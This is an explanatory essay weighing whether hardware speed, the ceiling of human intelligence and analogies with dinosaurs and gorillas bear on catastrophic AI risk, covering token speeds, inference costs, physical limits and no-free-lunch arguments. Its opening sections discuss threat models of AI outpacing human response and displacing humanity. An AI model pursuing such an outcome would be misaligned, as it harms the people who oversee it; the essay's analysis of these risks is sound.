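# Do Computing Speed and Human Intelligence Limit AI Risk? The Arguments, the Evidence and the Comparison with Dinosaurs

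## The three claims and what would count as evidence for them

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems, or people using them, do harm so great that civilisation never recovers, with human extinction as the extreme case. Researchers disagree widely about how large the risk is. Much of the argument depends on three claims, often made in passing. The first is that the speed of computers sets how soon, or how badly, things can go wrong. The second is that human minds are too limited to manage powerful technology. The third is that the fate of other species, above all the dinosaurs, shows what humanity should expect. Sceptics and worriers draw opposite conclusions from the same facts about hardware, minds and species.

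### Computing speed

"Compute" means the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI, and also the amount of calculation they perform. People measure that amount in FLOP (floating-point operations). One FLOP is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The totals are so large that people usually compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

Sceptics argue that hardware will slow AI progress. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, a catalogue of reasons not to worry about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), includes the views that Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is ending and that costs will soar as AI improves. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have similarly argued that strict "speed limits" hold back AI progress. A group of forecasters disputes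 their claim in AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology*.

People who worry about AI risk think faster hardware speeds up AI development. The philosopher Nick Bostrom concludes in *Superintelligence* (2014) that faster hardware is probably bad news, and *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists the reasons. Better hardware brings machine intelligence sooner and lets developers reach it by brute force, with less understanding of what they have built. It also enlarges the hardware overhang, the stock of machines on which a new AI method could immediately run at large scale, so the change is more abrupt and people have less chance to respond. Small projects, which Bostrom expects to care less about safety, also get a better chance of building machine intelligence first.

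The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Both think hardware matters, and the *Taxonomy* lists the end of Moore's law under the heading that superintelligence is very far away, which is a claim about timing. Slower hardware progress gives people more time, but whether that makes anyone safer depends on how they use it.

"Speed" also has several meanings. Language models read and write in tokens, units of text that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Serial speed is how fast one AI can take steps that each depend on the step before, measured in tokens per second. Throughput is the total work a set of machines does per second, counting every copy running side by side. Suppose 1,000 copies of a model each write 100 tokens per second. Their throughput is 100,000 tokens per second, but one copy still needs 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, to write a chain of reasoning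 a million tokens long. Buying ten times as many chips to run ten times as many copies would not shorten that time.

*Superintelligence 5*, an earlier guide in the same series, gives a human example. A person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times faster, but ten people searching at once would find it only a bit faster than one person would. Groups also have to split the task and talk to each other, and companies and governments often move more slowly than the people in them.

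Bostrom calls a mind that does what a human mind does, but much faster, a speed superintelligence. His simplest example, which *From HLAI to Superintelligence* quotes, is a brain copied into software. At 10,000 times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. The arithmetic is sound (eight hours times a million is a little over 900 years), but it covers only the thinking, and a month-long experiment would still take a month. Both the speed of real systems and the speed physics would allow can be measured.

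Quality of thought is different from speed and quantity. *Superintelligence 5* illustrates this with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones. A system with higher quality of thought can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do, however long they take. More compute may also improve quality, because developers can use it to train larger models, but running the same model on a faster chip only produces the same thoughts sooner.

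### Human intelligence

Sceptics who use the second comparison put humans near the top of the scale. One position in the *Taxonomy* is that intelligence has a fundamental ceiling at about the human level. A milder version is that machines may become cleverer than people but would gain little from it, because human intelligence already covers most of what intelligence can do. Katja Grace, who researches AI risk, calls the available room "headroom" in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) and points out that it differs by task. Nobody can beat a competent player at noughts and crosses, and AI probably cannot forecast the weather much further ahead than people can, because weather is chaotic. Grace nonetheless guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall.

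On the other side, the most quoted line comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, at the end of a discussion of genetic enhancement. Bostrom writes that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". They fill that niche "because we got there first", not because they are the best suited to it. Quotation collections sometimes credit the remark instead to Bostrom's *Science AMA series* (2014), a question session on Reddit.

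Bostrom's remark is part of an argument that biology could produce much cleverer people, though it is often taken as a verdict on human folly. Blind evolution made humans far more intelligent than their ape relatives, and nothing suggests that it stopped at the best mind a body can support. Civilisation also begins when some species first becomes clever enough to start one, and technology then changes much faster than brains evolve, so the first species to have computers is probably only just clever enough to have started a civilisation. This is a reasonable argument against a ceiling at the human level, but it doesn't show how much higher intelligence could go, or whether a species just clever enough to start a civilisation is clever enough to keep one.

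Others say directly that humans are incompetent. IFLScience's *Humans are the smartest and dumbest animal of all time, argues biologist* reports the view of a professor at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Intelligence that humans may be both the smartest and the stupidest species ever, because they have unrivalled intelligence but too little wisdom. "Stupid" here means unwise rather than unintelligent. A lack of wisdom could persist even in a species at the top of the range of intelligence, so someone could consistently believe that humans are near the ceiling and that they are incompetent. If both were true, AI could not outthink people by much or do much to rescue them.

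How far a mind could surpass human intelligence is also a separate question from how quickly AI will get there. Bostrom suggests that the distance between a very dull person and a genius is small on the full scale of possible minds, so AI might cross it quickly. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* objects that even if the human range is narrow, it doesn't follow that AI would cross it in days or weeks. The objection seems right, because a small increase in intelligence could still be hard to achieve.

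Human limits may also undermine the discussion itself. A participant in the Reddit session compared Bostrom to a bear writing about "superbears", which it would imagine with bigger claws but never as anything like a human being. Bostrom conceded that current thinking about superintelligence is quite likely very naive and advised against overconfidence, advice that applies to both reassuring and alarming forecasts.

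### Dinosaurs and other species

The history of the dinosaurs is a warning that a dominant group can die out. The non-avian dinosaurs (all of them except birds, which are their descendants) dominated life on land and then vanished 66 million years ago. Their history is also reassuring, because they had lasted for well over 100 million years without anything like human intelligence. Perhaps a group of animals doesn't need to be very intelligent to survive, and perhaps intelligence gives less power than people worried about AI suppose.

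Both sides also use comparisons with living animals. Bostrom's book compares humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. In a passage in the World Economic Forum's *Stephen Hawking* (2015), the physicist said that the danger from AI is competence rather than malice, and likened humanity to an anthill in the way of a hydroelectric project. Grace counters that elephants are much more intelligent than gnats, yet they do not rule gnats and have no obviously greater control over their surroundings. Grace argues that humans owe their power largely to sharing discoveries and accumulating them over generations, so even a genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water.

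These examples are hard to weigh against each other because each side picks the species. They also involve different kinds of causes. An asteroid impact killed the dinosaurs, while gorillas lost ground to another animal with its own purposes. In *The future of humanity*, Bostrom (2009) notes that humans have survived eruptions, impacts and other natural hazards for tens of thousands of years, and says the greatest dangers of this century come from technologies that humans are developing. If he is right, the dinosaurs' extinction is a poor guide to what would cause human extinction, even if it shows something about how secure a dominant group is.

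### Sooner, likelier, or with less time to respond

All three comparisons conflate three questions: how soon a catastrophe might happen, how likely it is overall, and how much time people would have to respond.

One of the first two claims can be true without the other, because a danger can be far off and still make up most of the total risk. When Bostrom was asked in the Reddit session about the most likely cause of extinction, he distinguished the biggest risk right now from the biggest risk overall. He said nuclear war might be high on the list for the next few years, while superintelligence posed practically no danger in 2014 but might pose far more later.

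Speeding up technology can bring a danger sooner and still lower the total risk. Hazard here means the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet, and it comes in two kinds. State hazard comes from living with a technology, such as nuclear arsenals, and adds up over the years. Step hazard comes from moving to a new level of technology and adds up with each advance. Faster progress can lower the total by leaving less time for state hazard to add up.

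Suppose, for illustration, that the world currently faces a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year, that building superintelligence adds a one-off risk of 10 per cent, and that success ends the yearly risk. If superintelligence arrives in 20 years, the total risk is about 26 per cent. If it arrives in 10, the total falls to about 19 per cent. But if having ten fewer years to prepare doubles the one-off risk to 20 per cent, the total is about 28 per cent, slightly higher than if superintelligence had arrived in 20 years.

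So the answer depends on how dangerous it is to wait. Bostrom thinks the yearly danger is low at present and that a ten-year delay would do little harm. In *Superintelligence 27*, Kenzi Amodei questions this with the "Great Filter" argument. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars and have seen no sign that any civilisation has spread among them, so at least one step towards doing so must be extremely hard. If that step lies ahead of us, something commonly destroys civilisations like ours. It is probably not an AI that goes on to colonise space, since astronomers would see that too, which leaves other dangers that may arrive while people wait. The argument is ingenious but fragile, because the hard step may lie far in the past, for instance in the origin of life, and an AI could also destroy its makers without colonising space.

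AI could also add to those other dangers. AI Impacts, a research group, describes the argument that AI will speed up the development of other harmful technologies. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is a more extreme version of the same worry, that some discovery may by default ruin any civilisation that makes it.

The third question is how long the response window would be, meaning the time between noticing a danger and the point at which acting no longer helps. *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024) quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who argues that if little calendar time separates the first serious warnings from highly capable AI, researchers and governments will have little chance to act on those warnings. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that challenges will arrive far faster than human institutions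 were built to handle.

AI's speed matters only relative to how fast society responds. Bostrom imagines a "universal accelerator" that makes everything happen faster, and observes that it would change no outcome. Faster AI leaves less time to respond only where laws, institutions and safety research fail to keep up. If AI also speeds up the people responding, they regain some of that time.

### AI in December 2026, and the kinds of evidence

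In December 2026, AI models write software, answer questions and carry out multi-step tasks, and AI companies use them in their own research. The response window is therefore a practical matter, and its length depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a warning came two doublings of AI capability before a danger. People would have eight months to act if capability doubled every four months, and two years if it doubled every year. The dispute over "speed limits" is therefore also about how much warning people can expect.

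Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of these claims. Physics can rule some things out, such as signals faster than light, but physical limits may be so far beyond present machines that they won't constrain AI soon. Mathematical models show what follows from stated assumptions about hazard and speed, but the assumptions have to be checked separately. Measurements of AI systems and companies are the most direct evidence on whether compute holds progress back, though they describe current methods, and companies choose what to publish. An incident proves that a certain failure can happen and shows how long people had to react, but it gives no failure rate unless someone has also counted the occasions when nothing went wrong. Psychology experiments can isolate a particular weakness of judgement, but they usually test individuals with little at stake, so it is uncertain how far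 they apply to a government with expert staff. Historical cases involve real stakes, but they are few and heavily biased, because no one would survive to record a catastrophe that killed everyone. Fossils and living animals cover by far the longest period and can show which traits went with survival, but they include no case of a species building its own rival.

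## Physical limits and the real speed of machine thought

People often argue that AI must think millions of times faster than humans because chips switch faster than neurons. A modern processor's clock ticks about a billion times a second, while a neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second and usually far less often. People who make this argument divide a billion by a hundred and treat the result, ten million, as the ratio of thinking speeds.

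### From clock ticks to tokens

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, the researcher Ege Erdil (2024) replied that no useful calculation finishes in one tick. Language models mostly run on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do many calculations side by side. Nearly all the work is matrix multiplication, which combines grids of numbers. On NVIDIA's A100 GPU, fetching a number from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and fetching one from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. With other delays added, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks. One large enough to keep the chip busy takes about 100 microseconds.

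A typical language model has around 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that must happen in order. At 100 microseconds each, these 200 multiplications take 20 milliseconds per token. The model can therefore write about 50 tokens per second, which is not far from human reading speed. The clock ticks some 28 million times between tokens.

The figure of 50 is a serial speed, and the chip's throughput is far higher, so Erdil prefers to compare total calculation. He estimates that the human brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about the same as one H100, the GPU that followed the A100. All eight billion people would then perform about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second. If AI systems did far more than that, Erdil would accept that their thinking had become faster in an important sense. A commenter objected that the brain figure measures activity inside the brain rather than what the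 brain produces, and that a program might reach the same answers with much less arithmetic. The objection is fair, and it makes comparisons in FLOP shaky too.

The weak step in the calculation is the assumption that each multiplication takes 100 microseconds. It takes that long only if the operator wants to use the chip efficiently. At 4.5 microseconds each, 200 multiplications would take 0.9 milliseconds, which allows more than 1,000 tokens per second. So 50 tokens per second was roughly the speed at which it made economic sense to run a large model in 2024, and companies have since gone well past it.

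In May 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis measured Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, at 981 tokens per second on machines built by the chipmaker Cerebras. According to Cerebras (2026), this was 6.7 times as fast as the best GPU-based service and 23 times as fast as the median one. In August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, also on Cerebras machines, for a small group of customers. By October the successor model, GPT-6 Astra, had its own Ultrafast mode on ordinary NVIDIA GPUs. Harris (2026) writes in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* that it is up to eight times faster than the standard mode, and any developer can buy it.

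Ordinary speeds have changed much less. OpenAI describes 750 tokens per second as up to 14 times its standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54. The median service for Kimi K2.6 ran at about 43. Erdil's figure is still a good guide to what most users get, though the fastest systems are almost 20 times faster. A million-token chain of reasoning takes more than five hours at 50 tokens per second and 22 minutes at 750.

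### Why faster output costs more

Someone has to pay for those 22 minutes. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, models the trade between serial speed and cost. To write a token, a GPU has to read the model's parameters (the numbers fixed by training, also called weights) from memory and do arithmetic with them. It can do both at once, so the slower job sets the pace. Let the model have N parameters of p bytes each. Let the memory deliver B bytes per second, let the chip do C FLOP per second, and let b users share it. The time per token is then the larger of

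pN / B and 2Nb / C.

Llama 3 8B, a small open model, has 8 billion parameters of two bytes each, and generating a token requires reading all of them. An H100 chip reads 3.3 trillion bytes per second, so each token takes about 5 milliseconds, which allows about 200 tokens per second. The arithmetic for one user's token takes only 16 microseconds, so the chip can serve about 300 users in the same 5 milliseconds. Serving fewer users raises the cost per token but doesn't speed up generation.

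A company can make a model generate text faster by spreading it over several GPUs, so that each reads only a share of the parameters. But the GPUs then have to exchange partial results about four times per layer, and each exchange takes longer as more GPUs are added. Beyond a certain point, extra GPUs slow the model down. In the simplest version of Erdil's model, Llama 3 70B peaks at 234 tokens per second on 26 H100s, and GPT-4 peaks at 56 tokens per second on 173 H100s, based on an unofficial account of its design.

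Top speed falls roughly with the square root of a model's size, so a model four times as large runs about half as fast. Starting from 400 tokens per second for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, this rule predicts 135 for a model with 70 billion parameters and 56 for one with 405 billion. Both are close to what the leading services achieved on NVIDIA chips. The rule applies to models that use all their parameters for every token. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion at a time, as VentureBeat (2026) explains, which is part of why it can run so fast. Operators can also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. This can halve the time per token without changing the quality of the text.

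The same hardware can serve many users slowly or one user quickly, a choice that *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) compares to one between a bus and a Ferrari. Customers pay extra for speed. Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a mode of Claude Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times as fast, and in April 2026 Xie and colleagues' firm spent 80 per cent of its AI budget on that mode.

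Cerebras machines are faster largely because they store the weights on the same chip as the processing cores, while a GPU stores them in separate memory chips beside the processor. Cerebras makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer, about the size of a dinner plate, and places memory among the cores. One wafer's memory delivers 21 million billion bytes per second, over 6,000 times the H100's rate. In a Cerebras post, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, Er (2026) attributes the speed to no longer having to move the weights.

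That is hard to reconcile with Erdil's model, in which doubling memory bandwidth alone cuts the time per token by at most 20 per cent, because communication delays matter more. Groq's chips, which also keep weights in on-chip memory, had up to 24 times the H100's bandwidth but were only two to three times faster than the best NVIDIA service. A wafer probably does better because it also reduces communication delays by putting cores that would otherwise sit on separate GPUs on the same piece of silicon.

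The drawback of this design is that each wafer holds only 44 gigabytes, compared with 288 for a current top GPU. *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* (Chieng, 2026) uses the example of Kimi K3, which has about three trillion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, each of its 93 layers needs about 16 gigabytes, and the whole model needs 59 wafers, including space for the users' text. Only intermediate results pass between wafers, and each transfer takes about 2 microseconds. The transfers add up to less than 0.12 milliseconds per token, so if they were the only delay, the model could generate more than 8,000 tokens per second. Cerebras advertises 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per second or more for models of this size.

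On-chip memory has almost stopped shrinking, and Cerebras's latest full change of manufacturing process raised a wafer's memory only from 40 to 44 gigabytes. Companies are therefore using wafers more sparingly. A GPU can process all the tokens of a prompt at once, but the answer has to be generated one token at a time, so it makes sense to use a different machine for each. *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026) reports that this arrangement produces five times as many tokens per megawatt at the same speed. NVIDIA and Cerebras announced a joint version on 1 December, according to GeekRadar's *NVIDIA and Cerebras split an AI answer between two machines* (2026).

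*LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, an essay by Gwern, lists ten other ways to speed up a model, including terser reasoning, programming languages designed for AI, and chips with one model's weights wired permanently into the circuits. Gwern would not be surprised if, together, they cut a programming task that took 1.5 seconds to about 10 milliseconds. This is a guess, and several of the methods involve a smaller or simpler model, which may write worse programs.

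### Tokens per second and speed of thought

People speak at about 150 words a minute. If four tokens make three words, the model's 750 tokens per second is nearly 34,000 words a minute, about 225 times as fast as a person talks. It could produce the text of an 80,000-word book in under two and a half minutes, while a person would need almost nine hours to read the book aloud.

The model does not necessarily think 225 times as fast, because current models write out long stretches of reasoning, often hidden from users, before they answer. Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a 200-word answer. At 750 tokens per second, that takes about 14 seconds. A person would need 80 seconds to speak the answer, so the ratio falls to about six, though the person may also have had to think first. In the Kimi K2.6 measurements, a 500-token answer should have taken half a second at 981 tokens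 per second, but the full response took 5.6 seconds because the model also had to process a 10,000-token prompt and reason about it.

Models also differ in how much they achieve per token. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of coding tasks and scored slightly higher. At the same number of tokens per second, it would finish in about a third of the time. Erdil made a similar point in 2024, when he wrote that GPT-3.5 produced text faster than GPT-4, but anyone with a hard problem would have said that GPT-4 was the quicker thinker.

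A model also spends time waiting for other things, such as a program to run or a web page to load. When Cerebras tested GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval, a collection of professional office tasks, Ultrafast mode finished 5.6 times faster than standard mode, although it wrote tokens up to 14 times faster. If it wrote tokens 14 times faster throughout, about 12 per cent of the original time went on things other than writing tokens, and even infinitely fast output would have made the work less than nine times faster. These are a vendor's own tests, and the true share may be smaller if the model did not always write at top speed. The gain would be smaller still in research that depends on slow experiments.

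A fairer comparison measures how long people and machines take to do the same tasks. Several participants in the discussion of Erdil's 2024 post thought that AI was, or would be, 10 to 100 times faster by this measure. Erdil also thinks AI can be faster than people, but he objects to the factor of ten million and to using it as evidence that AI will speed up history.

### The defence of the clock-speed argument

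Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to cause human extinction, gave a more careful version of the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They allow 1,000 transistor operations for each spike of a neuron, so a billion operations a second would match a million spikes a second. A fast neuron spikes about a hundred times a second, so they conclude that a machine could run human-quality thought 10,000 times faster, even on modern hardware. Critics replied that one spike may represent much more computation than 1,000 operations.

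Defenders of the passage answered that a spike might correspond to a million calculations, but if a machine does them in parallel, the time taken depends only on the longest chain of dependent steps. One floating-point multiplication takes about eight ticks, so a machine can do more than 100 in a row in 1,000 ticks. Signals also travel along nerves at no more than about 100 metres per second, and along wires at over half the speed of light, more than a million times faster. At least one critic was persuaded and withdrew the objection.

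A commenter under Erdil's post had already made another defence, based on power. A desktop processor gives off about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre and the brain about 0.01. Engineers can usually use extra power to run a processor's clock faster, so if someone worked out how to run the brain's computation in silicon, it could probably run far faster than it does in the brain, which runs on only about 20 watts.

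All of this concerns machines that nobody has built. An engineer in the same discussion estimated what it would take to run one copy of an old model, the size of GPT-3, with every layer at full clock speed. The machine would need a separate multiplier for each of the model's 175 billion weights, and about 310,000 times the silicon of an H100. It would be roughly a million times faster than a brain.

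Erdil replied that a version large enough to match the brain, with 10¹⁵ multipliers, would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes over three microseconds to cross a kilometre, so a single clock for the whole machine could tick only about 300,000 times a second, about 300 times the rate the engineer had assumed for the brain. The engineer answered that the machine would consist of many chips with their own clocks. Separate clocks would remove the limit on clock speed, but signals would still take just as long to travel between distant chips.

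Much of the disagreement depends on what "modern hardware" means. The book's claim is plausible if the term refers to modern transistors, but the measured speeds contradict it for the AI chips in today's data centres.

The speed of light also sets a rough upper limit on how fast a language model of the present kind could write. Suppose a machine is 10 metres across and each of the 200 successive multiplications requires a signal to cross it. Each crossing takes at least 33 billionths of a second, so a token takes at least 6.7 microseconds. That limits output to about 150,000 tokens per second, 200 times the speed of OpenAI's Ultrafast mode. If human speed means the speed of speech, Bostrom's imagined mind at 10,000 times human speed would need only about 33,000 tokens per second.

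At a million times human speed, it would need 3.3 million. Each multiplication would then have to finish in 1.5 billionths of a second, or about two clock cycles on an A100. Light travels only 45 centimetres in that time. A very compact machine, or a model with far fewer sequential steps, might avoid this limit. For anything built like today's models, 10,000 times human speed seems possible, but a million times does not.

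### Landauer's limit

Energy also limits computation. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough to erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses this to calculate a limit on arithmetic. A floating-point operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and puts out one, so it loses at least eight bits. Intermediate steps lose a few more, and Forethought rounds the total to 10. That gives a ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, about three million times Forethought's estimate of about 10¹³ for chips in 2025.

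Forethought's figure of 10¹³ FLOP per joule is slightly high for the chips of the time. An H100 does about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit FLOP per second on 700 watts, or 2.9 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, which is seven orders of magnitude below the physical ceiling. NVIDIA's newer B300 does 13.5 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit FLOP per second and would match Forethought's figure if it drew 1,350 watts. But arithmetic on 4-bit numbers erases fewer bits, so the ceiling rises as well. A reasonable range for the remaining gap is 6.5 to 7 orders of magnitude. The Cerebras wafer, the fastest hardware for a single user, does 15.6 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit FLOP per second on 25 kilowatts, which on paper is less than half as many FLOP per joule as an H100 at the same precision.

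Landauer's limit applies only to operations that destroy information. Reversible computing, which keeps enough information to run each step backwards, could in principle use less energy than the limit. But reversible circuits waste less energy the more slowly they run, so they would improve throughput more than serial speed.

The limit also doesn't show how much of the gap engineers can close. Forethought cites an estimate by the research group Epoch that the current way of making chips has room for about a 200-fold improvement. Going further would take a new kind of technology. If efficiency doubled every two years (an illustrative rate), a 200-fold improvement would take about 15 years, and an improvement of 6.5 orders of magnitude would take about 43 years.

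Computing could also grow by running more chips, and Forethought estimates how far the energy supply would allow this. AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity at the time of the estimate, and Forethought supposes that this share could grow a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these would increase the power available to AI chips by about five orders of magnitude, and capturing all the Sun's output would add nine more.

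The note's software estimate starts from the roughly 10²⁴ FLOP that a human brain performs while learning over a lifetime. Its guess for training GPT-6 was 10²⁹ FLOP, which suggests that training could become at least five orders of magnitude more efficient. Better data and better learning methods than the brain's might add 4 to 10 more, giving a middle estimate of 12 for software. Adding the gains from chips and Earth-based energy brings the total to about 23 orders of magnitude.

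Some of these figures are much more reliable than others. The heat released by erasing a bit is settled physics, while the software figure rests on guesses about how useful a brain's calculations are and how much could be gained from better teaching. Forethought calls the work a rough research note. Its energy figures measure what sunlight could supply, and nobody knows whether people would build the solar panels or pay for them.

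Physics therefore gives little support to the view that AI will soon stop improving for lack of room. Sceptics who point to the end of Moore's law have a better case if they mean the 200-fold improvement left in present chip-making, since nobody can promise that a new technology will arrive when it runs out. But the same physical limits would hold whether engineers took ten years or a thousand to approach them, so we cannot infer from them how soon a danger might arrive or how long people would have to respond. Serial speeds matter more for those questions, and they can change abruptly. The jump from about 54 to 750 tokens per second came from moving an existing model to different machines.

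## Is human intelligence close to the upper limit?

Physics allows far more computation than any machine now performs, but more computation might not produce much better thinking. The writer Kevin Kelly raised this doubt in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium in 2017. Temperature, speed and other physical quantities have limits, so Kelly expects intelligence to have one too. He says people assume that this limit is far above human intelligence, but he asks, "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?"

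Kelly also sees intelligence as many separate abilities rather than a single quantity. A squirrel, for example, can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly thinks designers always have to trade some abilities against others, so a mind built to do everything would, like a Swiss army knife, do many jobs passably and none very well. He concludes that AI will exceed people in many ways, but that no single system will do everything better than they do.

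Knowing that intelligence has a limit doesn't tell us where the limit is. Nothing can outrun light, but a cheetah running at 30 metres per second is ten million times slower than light. Trade-offs don't put the limit near the human level either, since Kelly expects machines to surpass people at one ability after another.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the idea that human minds are specialised, and concludes that machines can go well beyond them. Evolution fitted people for survival rather than chess. Magnus Carlsen, often called the best chess player ever, is good only by human standards, because programmers can now easily write software that beats him. Yann LeCun, one of the paper's authors, says people are limited at chess because they have too little memory to explore possible moves, according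 to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that brains are extremely general and that it is amazing people invented chess at all. But he agrees that any finite system must specialise to some degree, and doesn't claim that Carlsen plays perfectly.

### No free lunch

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel treats trade-offs as a general principle in *Superintelligence is a free lunch*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective. Hoel imagines an organism that is fitter than every living species in every environment. It would have to withstand more heat than bacteria at deep-sea vents and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Such an organism could not exist, because traits that help in one environment usually hurt in another. Hoel thinks the same is true of minds, so improving a brain or an AI system for one task makes it worse at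 others.

Hoel's principle is named after the "no free lunch" theorems of computer science, though Hoel does not base the argument on the mathematics. One of these theorems, by David Wolpert, is about learners that see some examples with yes-or-no labels and have to predict the labels of others. Averaged over all possible problems of this kind, every learner gets exactly 50 per cent of the unseen labels right.

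Suppose someone notes each morning for five days whether the sun has risen. There are 32 possible records. After four sunrises, only two remain possible, one with a fifth sunrise and one without. If all 32 were equally likely at the start, these two are still equally likely, so predicting a sunrise is no better than predicting darkness. Past experience doesn't help here because for every record in which a pattern continues, there is an equally likely one in which it breaks.

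Real problems contain patterns that almost all possible problems lack. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure the pattern in a string of data by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Of all possible strings of a given length, at most about one in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more, so an average over all possible problems is almost entirely an average over noise, from which nobody could learn anything. Real data compress well, and data from very different fields share some of the same kinds of pattern. When Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of airline delays and advertising clicks into images, networks designed for photographs could learn from them.

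Similar theorems apply to searching for the best of many options. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact conditions under which all search methods perform equally well on average. Every problem in the set must be equally likely, and shuffling the scores of the options in any problem must produce another problem in the set. Finding the highest point on a map doesn't meet these conditions, because shuffling the heights would put mountaintops next to sea floor, and no real landscape looks like that. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that if simpler problems are more likely, some learners do better than others on average. But the methods with the best guarantees would need unlimited computing time.

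In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) says that the theorems were never meant to suggest that all problems are equally likely. But he warns that showing that problems are not equally likely doesn't establish which method is best, so the theorems cannot show that AI will surpass people either. They do clearly allow one mind to be better than another at most of the problems that actually come up. As a reader of Hoel's essay pointed out, humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of things, even though the theorems hold.

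Hoel's broader principle doesn't need the theorems, but some evidence counts against it. If improving one mental ability usually cost another, people who were good at one kind of mental task would tend to be worse at others. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly and Hoel, points out that human abilities tend to go together. Savants, who combine one extraordinary skill with serious difficulties elsewhere, are rare exceptions. This pattern doesn't rule out trade-offs near the top of the range, since good health or schooling could raise all of a person's abilities at once. Hoel later added a note conceding that single AI agents now do well at many tasks, and now expects AI to match humans within a lifetime, but still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

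### What holds brains back

According to the same reply, human thought is limited mainly by biology. Brains use a lot of energy and give off heat, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Signals travel slowly along axons, the fibres that connect neurons. Smaller neurons could sit closer together, but our neurons are already near the size at which ion channels (the tiny gates that produce a neuron's signals) would set off false signals by opening at random.

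*Evolution of the human brain* (Hofman, 2014) reports that energy and heat alone would probably not stop the brain from growing until it was at least ten times its present size. Birth is probably not a hard limit either. The main constraint is wiring. Connecting every unit in a network to every other takes 90 connections for 10 units but 9,900 for 100. Large brains avoid this by connecting each unit to a smaller share of the others, but the wiring still takes up a growing share of the space. White matter, which consists mostly of long-distance fibres, makes up 9 per cent of a pygmy marmoset's brain and about 35 per cent of a human's. In a primate brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres, roughly twice the human size, white matter would fill about half the volume, and signals would have further to travel.

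Hofman calculates that a primate brain would reach its greatest processing power at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the present human size. In another model that Hofman describes, the best size is about twice the present one, and the human brain performs 20 to 30 per cent below the maximum, so reaching the maximum would raise processing power by only 25 to 43 per cent. Hofman concludes that humans have nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence.

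This is much better support for Kelly's suspicion than the no-free-lunch theorems, but it applies only to brains made of neurons and arranged like a primate's. Moving data also limits computers, but their signals travel far faster than nerve signals, and a data centre doesn't have to fit inside a skull.

### A larger primate brain

Neuroscientists used to consider the human brain exceptional among animals because it is seven or eight times as large as expected for a mammal of our weight. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her team tested this view by breaking brain tissue down into a liquid suspension of cell nuclei and counting samples to estimate the total number of neurons. They found about 86 billion in the human brain, roughly the number expected for a primate brain of that size.

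*The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) reports that the human brain is within 10 per cent of the size expected for a primate of human weight. On this account, gorillas and orangutans are unusual because their bodies are so large. The human cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, makes up 82 per cent of the brain's mass but holds only 19 per cent of its neurons, a similar share to that in other mammals.

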